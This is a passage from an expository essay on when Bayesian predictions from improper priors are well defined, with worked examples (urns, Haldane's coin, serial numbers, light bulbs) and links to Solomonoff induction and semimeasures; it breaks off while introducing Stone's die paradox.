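# When predictions from improper priors are well defined in universal induction and Solomonoff prediction

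## Probabilities as ratios, and how a total can fail

In Bayesian inference, a reasoner gives each hypothesis a weight before seeing any evidence, then adjusts the weights as observations come in. The starting weights make up the prior. They normally sum to one, as probabilities do, but statisticians also use improper priors, whose total is infinite. In many problems these still yield ordinary probabilities, because a Bayesian prediction is one total divided by another, and the quotient can have a definite value even when the prior is not a probability distribution.

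Sometimes, though, the quotient has no value. A total can also have the opposite defect and fall short of one. This happens in universal induction, Ray Solomonoff's idealised method of prediction in which the hypotheses are computer programs. In both cases, we need to determine which data, and which questions about them, give a definite answer.

### The ratio formula

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and we give the first possibility weight 3 and the second weight 1. The coin lands heads twice. How probable is a third head?

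The fair coin gives two heads a probability of 1/4, and the two-headed coin gives them probability 1. Multiply each probability by the hypothesis's weight and add: 3 × 1/4 + 1 × 1 = 7/4. This sum is the marginal likelihood of the data. In general, if hypothesis $i$ has prior weight $w_i$ and gives the data $x$ probability $P_i(x)$, then

$$m(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P_i(x).$$

(When the hypotheses form a continuum, such as every possible bias of a coin, an integral takes the place of the sum.) For three heads the same calculation gives 3/8 + 1 = 11/8. Dividing the second total by the first gives 11/14, or about 0.79, and that is the predicted probability of another head. Written out, the ratio formula is

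$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{m(xy)}{m(x)},$$

where $xy$ means $x$ followed by $y$. There is a longer route to the same number. One can first work out the posterior, meaning the weights after the data, rescaled to sum to one. Here it is 3/7 for the fair coin and 4/7 for the other. Averaging the two coins' chances of a head, 1/2 and 1, with those weights gives 11/14 again.

The weights 3 and 1 sum to 4 rather than 1, as a probability distribution would require, but this does not affect the prediction. Dividing both weights by 4 changes the two totals to 7/16 and 11/32, whose quotient is still 11/14. Any positive constant multiplies the numerator and denominator alike and cancels, so only the proportions between the weights affect a prediction. In *Conditional probability and improper priors*, Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2016) accordingly define a prior as a weighting together with all its positive multiples.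 They show that their theory is equivalent to one by Alfréd Rényi, who took conditional probabilities as the starting point.

A total of four is harmless because dividing by four rescales it to one, but no constant rescales an infinite total to one. An improper prior is therefore not just a probability distribution in unusual units. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (Robert and Rousseau, 2010) gives the usual condition: the posterior is still a proper probability distribution provided that $m(x)$ is finite for almost every $x$. The paper adds that $m$ is then no longer a probability distribution over the data. This follows because adding $m(x)$ over all possible data gives the prior's infinite total.

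### Infinite totals and empty ones

An urn example illustrates both sides of that condition. The urn holds tickets numbered from 1 to N, where N is unknown. We give every positive integer N the weight 1, so the total weight is infinite. Someone draws a ticket, puts it back, draws again, and gets ticket 1 both times.

An urn with N tickets gives ticket 1 a probability of 1/N at each draw. If every N has a prior weight of 1, the marginal likelihood of drawing ticket 1 twice is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which converges to π²/6, or about 1.645. For three draws of ticket 1 it is 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, or about 1.202. After two draws of ticket 1, the probability that the third is also ticket 1 is therefore 1.202/1.645, or about 0.73, so the prediction is well defined even though the prior has an infinite total.

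When only ticket 1 has been drawn, its marginal likelihood is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without bound. The total for "ticket 1, then some other ticket" is also infinite, so the predicted probability of a different ticket is infinity over infinity. For "ticket 1, then ticket 1 again", the numerator is finite and the denominator is infinite. Treating that ratio as zero fails because every other ticket would also get probability zero, and some ticket has to be drawn.

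When a probability has the form infinity over infinity, the limit found by counting through the integers depends on the order of counting. Suppose we ask, before any draw, whether N is even. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, …, half of the numbers are even in the long run. In the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, …, which has two odd numbers for each even one, a third are even. Both lists contain every positive integer exactly once, each with weight 1. The prior gives these weights but no order, so it does not determine the answer.

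Whether an answer is finite depends on the question as well as the data. After two draws of ticket 1, the probability that the urn holds just one ticket is 1/1.645, about 0.61, but the expected number of tickets is infinite, because multiplying each term 1/N² by N brings back the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. More data do not always help. Robert and Rousseau mention a prior that grows like $e^{\theta^2}$ in an unknown location θ, combined with observations from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails. Each new observation cuts the weight of remote values of θ only by a factor of about θ², and the exponential outgrows any power of θ, so the total stays infinite after any number of observations.

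The second failure is a ratio of zero over zero, which can occur even when the prior is finite. Suppose two hypotheses have weight 1/2 each, one that a binary sequence is all 0s and the other that it is all 1s. If the sequence begins 01, both hypotheses give this beginning probability zero, so $m(01)=0$. The totals for 010 and 011 are also zero, so the formula gives no prediction for the third digit. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, borrows a phrase to describe this, saying that the predictor goes "into a coma". This failure occurs only when every hypothesis gives the same data probability zero, since otherwise the hypotheses that do so drop out and the rest still give predictions. Including a fair coin among the hypotheses, with any positive weight, prevents the failure because a fair coin gives every finite string positive probability.

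Taraldsen and Lindqvist exclude both failures by allowing conditioning on an event A only if its size is greater than zero and less than infinity. "Size" here means a measure, which is a rule that assigns sets a non-negative number or infinity, so that the size of countably many separate pieces together is the sum of their sizes. Length on the real line is the standard example. The whole line has infinite length, but the stretch from 0 to 1 is still 1/4 of the stretch from 0 to 4, whether length is measured in metres or feet. A measure whose total is one is a probability measure.

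A measure with an infinite total can still be sigma-finite, meaning that the space can be cut into countably many pieces, each with a finite total. Length is sigma-finite because the line can be cut into intervals of length 1. The unit weights on the integers are sigma-finite too, with each integer as its own piece. The marginal likelihood of the urn's first ticket is not sigma-finite. Ticket number k has total 1/k + 1/(k+1) + …, which is infinite for every k, so any piece containing even one ticket number has an infinite total. The marginal likelihood of two draws is sigma-finite, because every pair of numbers has a finite total.

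Two papers disagree about whether a posterior exists when the data are not sigma-finite. In *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017), a posterior exists if and only if the data are sigma-finite. *Improper posteriors are not improper* (2017) also allows a posterior when they are not, though it may be improper. In the second theory, a single draw of ticket 1 would leave the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. N = 1 would then be three times as probable as N = 3, but neither would have a definite probability. The disagreement is partly about the word "posterior", and neither theory uses the single draw to give a probability that the next ticket will be different.

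### Weight that goes missing

A third failure is possible with binary strings. Writers on sequence prediction use "measure" in a narrower sense than the one above, to mean a function μ on finite strings that gives the empty string weight 1 and gives each string the same weight as its two one-digit extensions combined, $\mu(x)=\mu(x0)+\mu(x1)$. The uniform measure, which describes a fair coin, gives every string of length t the weight $2^{-t}$. For any such measure, the ratio formula gives predictions for 0 and 1 that sum to one wherever $\mu(x)$ is positive.

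A semimeasure relaxes both conditions. The empty string may have weight less than 1, and the extensions may sum to less than the string itself:

$$\mu(x)\ \ge\ \mu(x0)+\mu(x1).$$

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, describe a semimeasure $\mu$ as a "defective" probability measure with a gap. The size of the gap at $x$, $\mu(x)-\mu(x0)-\mu(x1)$, is the semimeasure loss.

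A small machine shows how such a gap arises. It reads fair coin flips, written as 0s and 1s, and prints binary digits that it cannot change later. The first flips determine its entire output.

| Flips | Output | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1s for ever | 1/2 |
| 01 | a single 0, then nothing more | 1/4 |
| 000 | 0s for ever | 1/8 |
| 001 | a 0, then 1s for ever | 1/8 |

Let the weight of a string be the chance that the output begins with it. The string 0 has weight 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2, while 00 and 01 have weight 1/8 each. After a 0, the ratio formula therefore gives probability 1/4 that the next digit is 0 and 1/4 that it is 1. Both ratios are well defined, since the weights are finite and the divisor is not zero, but they sum to only 1/2. The other half is the probability that no digit follows. One can rescale the two predictions to 1/2 and 1/2, as Solomonoff normalisation does at every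 step, but this assumes that another digit will come.

### Programs as hypotheses

Universal induction applies the same construction to a much more powerful machine. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, describes it as Bayesian induction over the inputs to a universal Turing machine, with more weight on shorter inputs. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. The version used here is monotone, meaning that it reads its input and writes its output in one direction only, like the small machine in the table. It is universal if it can imitate every other monotone machine after reading a code that specifies which one.

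An input that makes the machine print something is a program, and each program serves as a hypothesis about where the data came from. A program of ten binary digits has weight $2^{-10}$, about one in a thousand, and one of twenty digits about one in a million. These weights are simply the chances of hitting on the program by flipping a coin for every digit. Solomonoff's prior $M(x)$ is the probability that a universal monotone machine, with fair coin flips as its input, outputs something that begins with $x$. As a sum,

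$$M(x)=\sum_{p}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program p. The sum runs over minimal programs, those that produce $x$ and stop producing it if one removes their last digit. Without that restriction the same coin flips would count several times over. In the table, the one-flip input 0 is enough to get a 0 printed, so its weight of 1/2 already includes all the longer inputs that start with 0.

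Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, distinguish programs that fix their output outright from samplers, which use the later coin flips as a source of randomness. Two of Young's examples, made for another purpose, show how both kinds affect a prediction. One machine prints 0s forever, whatever its input. The other copies its input to its output, so it behaves like a fair coin when its input is coin flips. The first gives ten 0s in a row probability 1, and the second gives them probability 1/1024. If these are the only two hypotheses and their codes are equally long, the ratio formula puts the chance of another 0 after those ten at 2049/2050. If the copying machine's code were three digits shorter, its initial weight would be eight times as large, but the ten 0s would still outweigh that advantage, and the chance of another 0 would drop only to 257/258.

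$M$ is itself a marginal likelihood, though the definition by coin flips hides this. Wood and colleagues bring it out by sorting the programs. Each program that produces output consists of a code for some machine $T_i$ followed by an input for that machine. Collect the programs that share a code, and the sum becomes

$$M(x)=\sum_i 2^{-\ell(c_i)}\,\lambda_i(x),$$

where $c_i$ is the code of machine $T_i$ and $\lambda_i(x)$ is the chance that $T_i$, with coin flips as its input, outputs something beginning with $x$. This is the formula for $m(x)$ from the coin example, with one hypothesis per machine and $2^{-\ell(c_i)}$ as the prior weight. No code is the beginning of another, and for that reason the weights sum to at most one. Solomonoff's prior is therefore not improper.

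Two of the failures cannot happen with $M$. $M(x)$ is a probability, so it is never infinite, and it is never zero because every finite string is printed by some program. The third failure does occur, starting with the first digit. A universal machine can imitate a machine that never prints anything. If the code for that machine is k digits long, then with probability at least $2^{-k}$ no output ever appears, so $M(0)+M(1)$ is at most $1-2^{-k}$. For this reason, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, class $M$ as a semimeasure and not a measure. The philosophical paper *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) puts the word "probability" in quotation marks for the same reason when it introduces the prior.

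Troiani and Murfet connect these ideas to ordinary statistics, with its continuous parameters and integrals. For a broad class of computable statistical models, they construct a single machine that uses coin flips to pin down a parameter value on an increasingly fine grid, printing simulated data as it goes. At step t, the grid is fine enough that the logarithm of the probability is off by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the series from the urn, so the machine's probability for data of any length stays within a factor of $e^{\pi^2/6}$, about 5.2, of the model's marginal likelihood. $M$ includes this machine among its hypotheses, so it is always at least a fixed fraction of that marginal likelihood. The theorem assumes a prior that integrates to one over a bounded set of parameters, so it does not cover the urn with its unit weights.

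## When a prior with an infinite total gives definite predictions

The urn with unit weights gives no prediction after one draw of ticket 1 and definite predictions after two. The difference lies in the marginal likelihood. After data $x$, an improper prior gives definite predictions if

$$0<m(x)<\infty.$$

This condition applies only to the observed data. Sigma-finiteness is stricter because it also covers data that could have been observed but weren't. A prior can meet the condition for some data but not for others, as the coin prior below does.

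When the condition holds, dividing by $m(x)$ makes the posterior weights sum to one. The posterior then serves as a proper prior for later observations, and the original prior's infinite total has no further effect.

Later observations cannot bring the infinity back. No hypothesis gives a longer string more probability than it gives the beginning of that string, so $P_i(xy)\le P_i(x)$. Multiplying by the weights and adding gives $m(xy)\le m(x)$. If $m(x)$ is finite, so is $m(xy)$, and the condition holds again after any $y$ of positive weight. (For measurements on a continuous scale, densities replace probabilities, and there can be exceptional values of $y$, but their combined probability is zero.)

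Successive predictions also agree with one another. If each hypothesis's own predictions for the next symbol sum to one, then $m(xy)$ summed over every possible $y$ equals $m(x)$, and the predictions of the mixture sum to one as well. For two steps,

$$\frac{m(xy)}{m(x)}\times\frac{m(xyz)}{m(xy)}=\frac{m(xyz)}{m(x)}.$$

The middle total cancels, so predicting $y$ and then $z$ gives the same probability as predicting the pair at once.

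An infinite $m(x)$, however, can become finite with the next observation. The number of observations needed depends on the prior and the model.

### A normal mean

Suppose that each measurement of an unknown quantity θ has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. A flat prior gives every interval of θ a weight equal to its length. The marginal likelihood of one measurement is the area under a normal curve:

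$$m(x)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(x-\theta)^2/2}\,d\theta=1.$$

It is 1 for every $x$, so a single measurement is enough. The prediction for a second measurement $y$ is

$$\frac{m(x,y)}{m(x)}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi}}\,e^{-(y-x)^2/4},$$

a normal distribution with mean $x$ and variance 2. One unit of variance comes from the error in the new measurement and one from the error in the old. If the first measurement is 10, the second has a 95% chance of lying within 2.77 of 10. After $n$ measurements the prediction centres on their average and has variance $1+1/n$.

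We can check this interval without a prior. For any θ, the difference between two measurements has mean 0 and variance 2, so 95% of the time the second measurement falls within 2.77 of the first.

A statistician can condition on a reading of exactly 10 even though it has probability zero under a continuous distribution. Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026) explain why in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, which replies to a preprint that questioned this. They say the statistician first conditions on the measurement as a variable, which gives one distribution for each possible reading, and only then puts in the reading obtained. Conditioning on an isolated event of probability zero would be ambiguous, because different sequences of events shrinking towards it can give different answers. Their formula for a conditional density has the same requirement, that the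 density of the data be positive and finite.

If the size σ of the error is also unknown, one measurement is no longer enough. *On Bayes' theorem for improper mixtures* (McCullagh and Han, 2011) uses priors that are flat in θ and proportional to $1/\sigma^p$ in σ. With $p=1$, any two different measurements make the marginal likelihood $m$ finite. The prediction for the next measurement is then a Student t distribution, a bell-like curve with heavier tails than the normal. After readings of 9 and 11, the central 95% of the prediction runs from about −12 to 32, because two readings give little information about σ. Two identical readings leave $m$ infinite, because the smaller σ is, the better it fits them. An instrument that rounds its readings can easily produce such a tie.

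In some models, $m$ stays infinite no matter how much data is collected. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* takes a measurement whose mean is the sum of two unknowns, $\theta_1+\theta_2$, with a flat prior on both. Measurements narrow down the sum, but infinitely many pairs share any given sum, so $m$ is infinite. A proper prior on $\theta_1$ alone is enough to make it finite. Without it, the problem is easy to miss, because each unknown still has a proper distribution once the other is fixed. A Gibbs sampler, a simulation that redraws each unknown in turn from such a distribution, will still produce numbers, although there is no joint probability distribution for it to sample from.

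### Haldane's coin

Haldane's prior, named after J. B. S. Haldane, gives a coin's chance $p$ of heads the weight $1/(p(1-p))$. Near $p=0$ this behaves like $1/p$, whose integral down to zero is infinite, and near $p=1$ the same happens in mirror image. For a particular sequence with $h$ heads and $t$ tails,

$$m=\int_0^1 p^{h-1}(1-p)^{t-1}\,dp=\frac{(h-1)!\,(t-1)!}{(h+t-1)!},$$

provided that $h$ and $t$ are both at least 1. Otherwise the integral is infinite. A head multiplies the weight by $p$ and removes the infinity at 0, while a tail multiplies it by $1-p$ and removes the infinity at 1. Both have to occur before the prior gives predictions.

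The formula gives $m=1$ for a head followed by a tail and $m=1/2$ for head, tail, head, so the probability of a head after the first two tosses is 1/2. After head, tail, head, the probability of another head is 2/3. The product of these two predictions is 1/3, which matches the probability of two more heads predicted directly from the first two tosses. In general, as McCullagh and Han note, the predicted probability of a head is $h/(h+t)$, the proportion of heads so far.

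A uniform prior on $p$ gives a different formula, $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$, known as Laplace's rule of succession. The two are closely related. One head and one tail turn Haldane's weight into a uniform one, so Haldane's prior after $h$ heads and $t$ tails predicts just as the uniform prior does after one head and one tail fewer. Gnedin (2026), in *Exchangeable testing against an unknown benchmark*, treats such shifts in the counts for a wide class of priors, and observes that the choice of prior matters mainly in small and moderate samples. After three heads and a tail, Haldane's prior gives a head probability 0.75 and the uniform prior gives it 0.67. After 300 heads and 100 tails the figures are 0.75 and 0.749. (Readers of Gnedin should note that the paper's introduction uses the name "Haldane's prior" for a different and proper one, half uniform and half concentrated on certain success.)

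After ten heads in a row, $m$ is still infinite. It is 1/10 for ten heads and then a tail, and infinite for eleven heads, so the predicted probability of another head is infinity over infinity. If we cut the prior off just short of 0 and 1 and move the cuts outwards, the probability of a tail tends to zero, even after a single head. A forecaster who accepted that limit would be certain after one head that every later toss would also be heads. The ratio formula does not give this certainty, and it gives a definite prediction once a tail appears. After ten heads and a tail, the probability of a head is 10/11.

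Every improper prior has this gap when each observation has only finitely many possible values. For coin tosses, the totals for "heads first" and "tails first" add up to the prior's total, which is infinite, so at least one of them is infinite. After that outcome, the same argument applies to the second toss, and then to every later toss. So there is always an endless sequence of tosses along which the prior never gives definite predictions. Universal induction also predicts binary strings, so the argument bears on any weighting of programs with an infinite total. It doesn't apply to the normal measurements because they have infinitely many possible values, over which the infinite total can be spread in finite amounts.

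### Serial numbers

The same thing happens with serial numbers, which are whole numbers. Suppose a factory has numbered its machines from 1 to an unknown N, and we see numbers drawn at random like the urn's tickets, again with weight 1 on every N. If the first number is 60, N can't be below 60, and the remaining sum, 1/60 + 1/61 + 1/62 + …, diverges as the urn's did.

If the second number is 40, it rules out nothing further, but the sum becomes 1/60² + 1/61² + 1/62² + …, or about 0.0168, so predictions are possible.

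Capping N shows the difference. The cap makes the prior proper, so every event has a definite probability. The table gives the probability that N exceeds 1,000 under two caps.

| Numbers seen | N at most a million | N at most a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 60 and 40 | 0.059 | 0.059 |

After one number, the answer depends on the cap and slowly approaches 1 as the cap rises. After two numbers, the answer is 0.059 to three decimal places regardless of the cap, and the prior without a cap gives the same value.

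Given both numbers and no cap, N has about an even chance of being at least 119. The next number has probability 0.496 of exceeding 60, but its expected value is infinite because the probability of a next number $k$ falls off only like $1/k^2$.

A definite prediction can still be a poor one. For any large N, the third of three numbers is the largest about a third of the time, since each is equally likely to be the largest. After two large numbers, however, the flat prior predicts a new largest number with probability about a half. It favours large values of N because it gives the range from 1,000 to 2,000 ten times the weight of the range from 100 to 200. A prior weight of 1/N, also improper, gives those two ranges almost equal weight. It yields definite predictions after only one number, and after two, its probability of a new largest number is about a third, which matches the frequency.

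### Rényi's conditional probabilities

These calculations leave open what an infinite prior means before any data arrive. Under the flat prior on θ, the probability that θ lies between 0 and 1 is undefined, but it becomes definite once we know that θ lies in a longer finite interval. Rényi built his theory on conditional probabilities like this one.

A Rényi space, as Taraldsen and Lindqvist define it, consists of a set of possibilities, a collection of permitted conditions, and a probability distribution for each condition. Joining two permitted conditions with "or" must give a permitted condition, countably many of them must cover the whole set, and the empty set is not among them. The distributions must also fit together. If condition $B_1$ lies inside condition $B_2$, then $B_1$ has positive probability given $B_2$, and

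$$P(A\mid B_1)=\frac{P(A\cap B_1\mid B_2)}{P(B_1\mid B_2)}.$$

This is the usual rule for conditional probability, applied within $B_2$. The whole set need not be a permitted condition, and under the flat prior it is not one.

The structure theorem links such families to sigma-finite measures. A sigma-finite measure yields a Rényi space when one divides the measure of each part by the measure of the condition. The theorem gives the converse: every Rényi space comes from some sigma-finite measure, which is unique up to a constant multiple. To recover that measure, choose any permitted condition $B_0$, call its weight 1, and define the weight of every other permitted condition by comparison:

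$$\mu(B)=\frac{P(B\mid B_0\cup B)}{P(B_0\mid B_0\cup B)}.$$

For the flat prior, let $B_0$ be the interval from 0 to 1 and $B$ the interval from 5 to 8. Given that θ lies in one or the other, the probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4, so $B$ has weight 3, which is its length. The weights of smaller sets follow by proportion, and those of larger sets by addition. Anyone who accepts the conditional probabilities therefore also accepts the infinite measure. Rényi's earlier 1955 definition was broader, and Taraldsen and Lindqvist point out that it admits families of conditional probabilities that no single sigma-finite measure generates.

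Taraldsen and Lindqvist use this as a foundation for statistics by defining the parameter and the data on one underlying Rényi space. The statistical model is the conditional distribution of the data given the parameter, the posterior is the conditional distribution of the parameter given the data, and Bayes' theorem follows from these definitions. Van Biesbroeck (2024), in *Properly constrained reference priors decay rates for efficient and robust posterior inference*, adopts their framework to choose priors that let the data determine as much of the posterior as possible. Van Biesbroeck proves that, under mild conditions, a single Rényi space can contain both a parameter and an infinite sequence of observations. Prediction requires this because past and future observations must belong to the same model.

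When an analyst multiplies a proper prior for $\theta_1$ by an improper one for $\theta_2$, the proper factor is the distribution of $\theta_1$ given $\theta_2$. It is not the marginal distribution of $\theta_1$, because summing over all values of $\theta_2$ gives every possible range of $\theta_1$ an infinite total. Confusing the two distributions is one source of the marginalisation paradox, in which two apparently valid calculations give different posteriors.

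Rényi's approach also covers improper posteriors, such as the one left by a single draw of ticket 1. Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist (2018), in *Statistics with improper posteriors*, prove that conditioning on any data, sigma-finite or not, yields a well-defined family of conditional probabilities. They use Haldane's prior as an example. After a single head, that prior becomes the weight $1/(1-p)$, whose total is infinite. If we know that $p$ lies between 1/4 and 3/4, the probability that it exceeds 1/2 is $\ln 2/\ln 3$, or about 0.63, up from 1/2 before the toss. Under the same restriction, the next toss is a head with probability 0.54. Without such a restriction on $p$, the next toss has no definite probability.

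*Improper posteriors are not improper* concludes that an improper posterior may mean only that the analyst needs more data, not that the prior was wrong. That is sound advice for Haldane's coin, where one tail is enough, but it does not help with the sum of two unknowns, where further measurements of the same kind never make the posterior proper.

### Improper priors as limits

Taraldsen and Lindqvist report that when they present this theory, audience members often object that improper priors are just limits of proper ones and need no theory of their own. They reply that real numbers are limits of rational numbers, and mathematicians can construct them that way, but most people then use the real numbers directly, according to their own axioms. The flat prior likewise arises as the limit of uniform distributions from $-n$ to $n$, but in Rényi's theory the collection of those distributions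 already defines it, without taking a limit.

A theorem by Bioche and Druilhet, reviewed in *On the proper treatment of improper distributions*, supports the objection. Suppose a sequence of priors converges once each is allowed to be rescaled by a constant. If the probability of the data varies continuously with the parameter, the posteriors converge in the same sense. In the serial-number example, as the cap on N rises, the predictions made after seeing two numbers converge to those of the uncapped prior.

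But no single proper prior gives a good approximation for all data. In the normal example, suppose that θ has a uniform prior from −1,000 to 1,000. After a reading of 3, the predictions are almost the same as those from the flat prior. After a reading of 5,000, the posterior concentrates just below 1,000, so the prediction for the next reading centres on about 1,000 instead of 5,000. A wider range has the same problem with readings far enough outside it. Hirotugu Akaike made this point in 1980, and argued that an improper prior corresponds more closely to a sequence of proper priors that adapt to the data.

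Taking a limit can also suggest a prediction that does not exist. McCullagh and Han note that every measure in a sequence may give a finite total to some set of data while their limit gives it an infinite one. Conditional distributions then exist for every measure in the sequence, but not for the limit. The probabilities after serial number 60 are an example. Each cap gives an answer, but the uncapped sum has no value, so the trend as the cap rises describes only the capped cases.

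When $m(x)$ is finite, Rényi's theory and a suitable limit give the same predictions, so the dispute is about what justifies them. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that an improper prior has meaning only as the limit of a well-defined sequence of proper ones, and McCullagh and Han report that almost all writers accept this, even those who otherwise disagree. The statistician Dennis Lindley adopted Rényi's axioms in place of the usual ones in his 1965 textbook because they make the conditioning event explicit. But by 1973, as McCullagh and Han recount, he had concluded that the rules of probability require every prior to be proper.

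### A random set of parameters

McCullagh and Han accept Lindley's premise that a probability distribution must total one, but not his conclusion. In their reading, an improper prior describes a random collection of infinitely many parameter values, and the probability distribution is over such collections.

A Poisson process scatters points at random so that the counts in separate regions are independent. The prior weight of a region becomes the average number of points in it, called the intensity. Under Haldane's prior, each point is a coin with bias $p$. The weight of the range from $p=1/4$ to $p=3/4$ is $2\ln 3$, so on average about 2.2 coins have biases in that range. Infinitely many more have biases near 0 and near 1.

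If we toss every coin in the collection twice, on average one coin gives a head and then a tail, and one gives a tail and then a head, because $m=1$ for each of these sequences. Infinitely many coins give two heads, and infinitely many give two tails. Of the coins that gave a head and then a tail, an average of half a coin gives a head on the third toss and half a coin gives a tail. The marginal likelihood $m(x)$ is therefore the expected number of coins that produce $x$, and the ratio formula divides the expected number that go on to produce $y$ by the expected number that produced $x$.

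Two conditions let a prior with an infinite total give definite predictions. The countability condition, due to J. F. C. Kingman, requires the measure to be a sum of countably many finite measures, and it guarantees that the random collection exists. It is weaker than sigma-finiteness. For example, the outcome of two heads has an infinite total under Haldane's prior, so the measure on the data is not sigma-finite. But one can divide the range of $p$ into countably many pieces of finite weight, each of which contributes a finite amount to that total, so Kingman's condition holds.

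Under the finiteness condition, an observer must fix, before looking, a set of possible data whose expected number of occurrences is positive and finite. For two tosses, the set containing head–tail and tail–head qualifies, but any set that includes head–head does not. The observer then records every observed sequence that falls in the set, and the number of these is certain to be finite. Given the record, each coin's bias has the posterior that the ordinary Bayesian formula gives, independently of the other coins. The choice of set does not affect these posteriors, but it does matter if the observer records only how many sequences fell in the set and not which ones.

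An infinite sum of weights thus becomes an ordinary expected count, within the standard axioms. But someone with a single coin did not draw it from an infinite collection in any obvious sense. McCullagh and Han suggest that an improper prior suits a class of problems that share a mathematical form, each with its own parameter, whereas a specific scientific question calls for a proper prior. They also warn that their result does not make improper priors optimal for a single problem. An estimate based on an improper prior may be inadmissible, meaning that another estimate does at least as well for every parameter value and better for some.

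### Expected counts

Expectation measures extend this way of counting beyond Bayesian priors. In *Probability via Expectation Measures* (2024), an experiment yields a number of observations in each of several separate sets, whereas in Kolmogorov's standard theory it has a single outcome, which falls into exactly one of them. The expectation measure of a set is the average number of observations in it. For three fair coins tossed together, the measure is 1.5 for heads and 1.5 for tails, with a total of 3.

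*Information Theory for expectation measures* (Harremoës, 2025) allows totals below one, above one and infinite, so a total of one is a special case. Under this interpretation, the small machine's two predictions after a 0 sum to 1/2 because that is the expected number of second digits. Semimeasure loss is therefore a shortfall in an expected count rather than a defect in a probability. With an improper prior, the expected number of parameter values is infinite.

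Harremoës draws on a theorem that every measure meeting Kingman's condition is the expectation measure of some Poisson process. The measure's total is the expected number of points. If the total is finite, dividing the measure by it gives the distribution of a point's location when the process produces exactly one point. This works even if the expected number is, say, three. If the expected number is infinite, the process has zero probability of producing exactly one point, so the question of where that point would lie has no answer until the data make the expected number finite.

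The paper also splits its measure of the difference between two expectation measures into information about the number of observations and information about their composition once that number is known. Normalising both expectation measures removes the first part, so a normalised prediction leaves out how many symbols to expect. Harremoës discusses Bayesian priors in a separate preprint, *Improper Priors via Expectation Measures* (2025), which has not been peer reviewed.

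## Where an infinite prior misleads

When $m(x)$ is finite, all the predictions made after $x$ agree with one another, but they can still contradict other calculations that look equally sound. The statisticians Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid published an example in 1972, and in 1973 they and James Zidek published a family of such examples, called the marginalisation paradoxes.

### Two light bulbs

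Their 1972 example concerns two exponential lifetimes, such as those of light bulbs that fail at a constant rate. Brand A bulbs fail at the rate θφ and brand B bulbs at the rate φ, so brand B lasts θ times as long on average. Suppose that θ is either 1 or 4, with weight 1/2 each, and that φ has a flat prior over all positive values. We test one bulb of each brand. Brand A's lasts for a time $x$ and brand B's for a time $y$, and the ratio $z=y/x$ is 1. We want the probability that θ = 1, meaning that the brands are equally good.

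A change in φ stretches or shrinks both lifetimes by the same factor, so the distribution of the ratio depends only on θ:

$$p(z\mid\theta)=\frac{\theta}{(\theta+z)^2}.$$

At $z=1$ this is 1/4 for θ = 1 and 4/25 for θ = 4. The prior weights are equal, so the probability that θ = 1 is 0.25/0.41, or 0.61.

We can also start from the two lifetimes themselves. Their joint density, integrated over the flat prior on φ, is

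$$\int_0^\infty \theta\varphi^2e^{-\varphi(\theta x+y)}\,d\varphi=\frac{2\theta}{(\theta x+y)^3}=\frac{2\theta}{x^3(\theta+z)^3}.$$

This is finite for every pair of lifetimes, so the condition on $m$ holds. The factor $2/x^3$ is the same for both values of θ and cancels. At $z=1$ the remaining factors are 1/8 and 4/125, so the probability that θ = 1 is now 0.80.

A tester who is told only that the ratio is 1 seems justified in answering 0.61, but also knows that learning $x$, whatever its value, will change the answer to 0.80. This cannot happen with a proper prior, because the probability before learning $x$ is an average of the probabilities after learning it.

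These paradoxes turned Lindley against Rényi's theory. In his comment on the 1973 paper, quoted in *Improper posteriors are not improper*, he wrote that "impropriety must go" and retracted the ideas in his own textbook. Forty years later, he told an interviewer that his reaction had been "Good heavens, the world is collapsing about me."

Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist reply that the two calculations condition on different quantities. With a flat prior on φ, every range of the ratio has an infinite total, so the ratio is not sigma-finite and cannot by itself give θ a probability. The probability of 0.61 is conditional on the ratio and φ, and is the same for every φ, while 0.80 is conditional on the ratio and $x$, and is the same for every $x$. The paradox arises from dropping φ or $x$ from the condition on the grounds that the answer does not depend on it. They point out that this step is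 valid for probability distributions, and for improper ones if the totals are sigma-finite both with and without the dropped quantity. A statistician who starts from the distribution of the ratio alone, without φ, may use 0.61, but has then made a different initial assumption.

The reply removes the contradiction, but the tester who knows only the ratio still has no answer. It also doesn't show whether 0.80 is sensible for someone who knows both lifetimes. To check, we can cap φ at some large value M, which makes the prior proper. The ratio alone then gives 0.61 for every M. With both lifetimes, the formula in *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* gives an answer that depends on $x$. For a cap of 500, it is 0.80 at $x=1$ but 0.41 at $x=0.001$.

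Under this prior, lifetimes of 0.001 or less have a probability of about 39% before the test, since most of the prior's weight is on high failure rates. Raising the cap to a million moves the answer 0.41 to a lifetime 2,000 times shorter, but lifetimes at least that short still have a probability of 39%. For any fixed $x$, the answer tends to 0.80 as the cap rises, but at every cap a large share of the data falls where 0.80 is wrong.

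### Stone's die

Stone published a starker example in 1976, and *On the Flatland paradox and limiting arguments* (Druilhet, 2015) sets it out in detail. A four-sided die has faces marked $a$, $b$, $a^{-1}$ and $b^{-1}$. Someone rolls it an unknown number of times and writes the results in a row, erasing both faces whenever one follows its inverse. Call the resulting row θ. One more roll, under the same rule, turns θ into $x$. We see only $x$ and have to guess θ.

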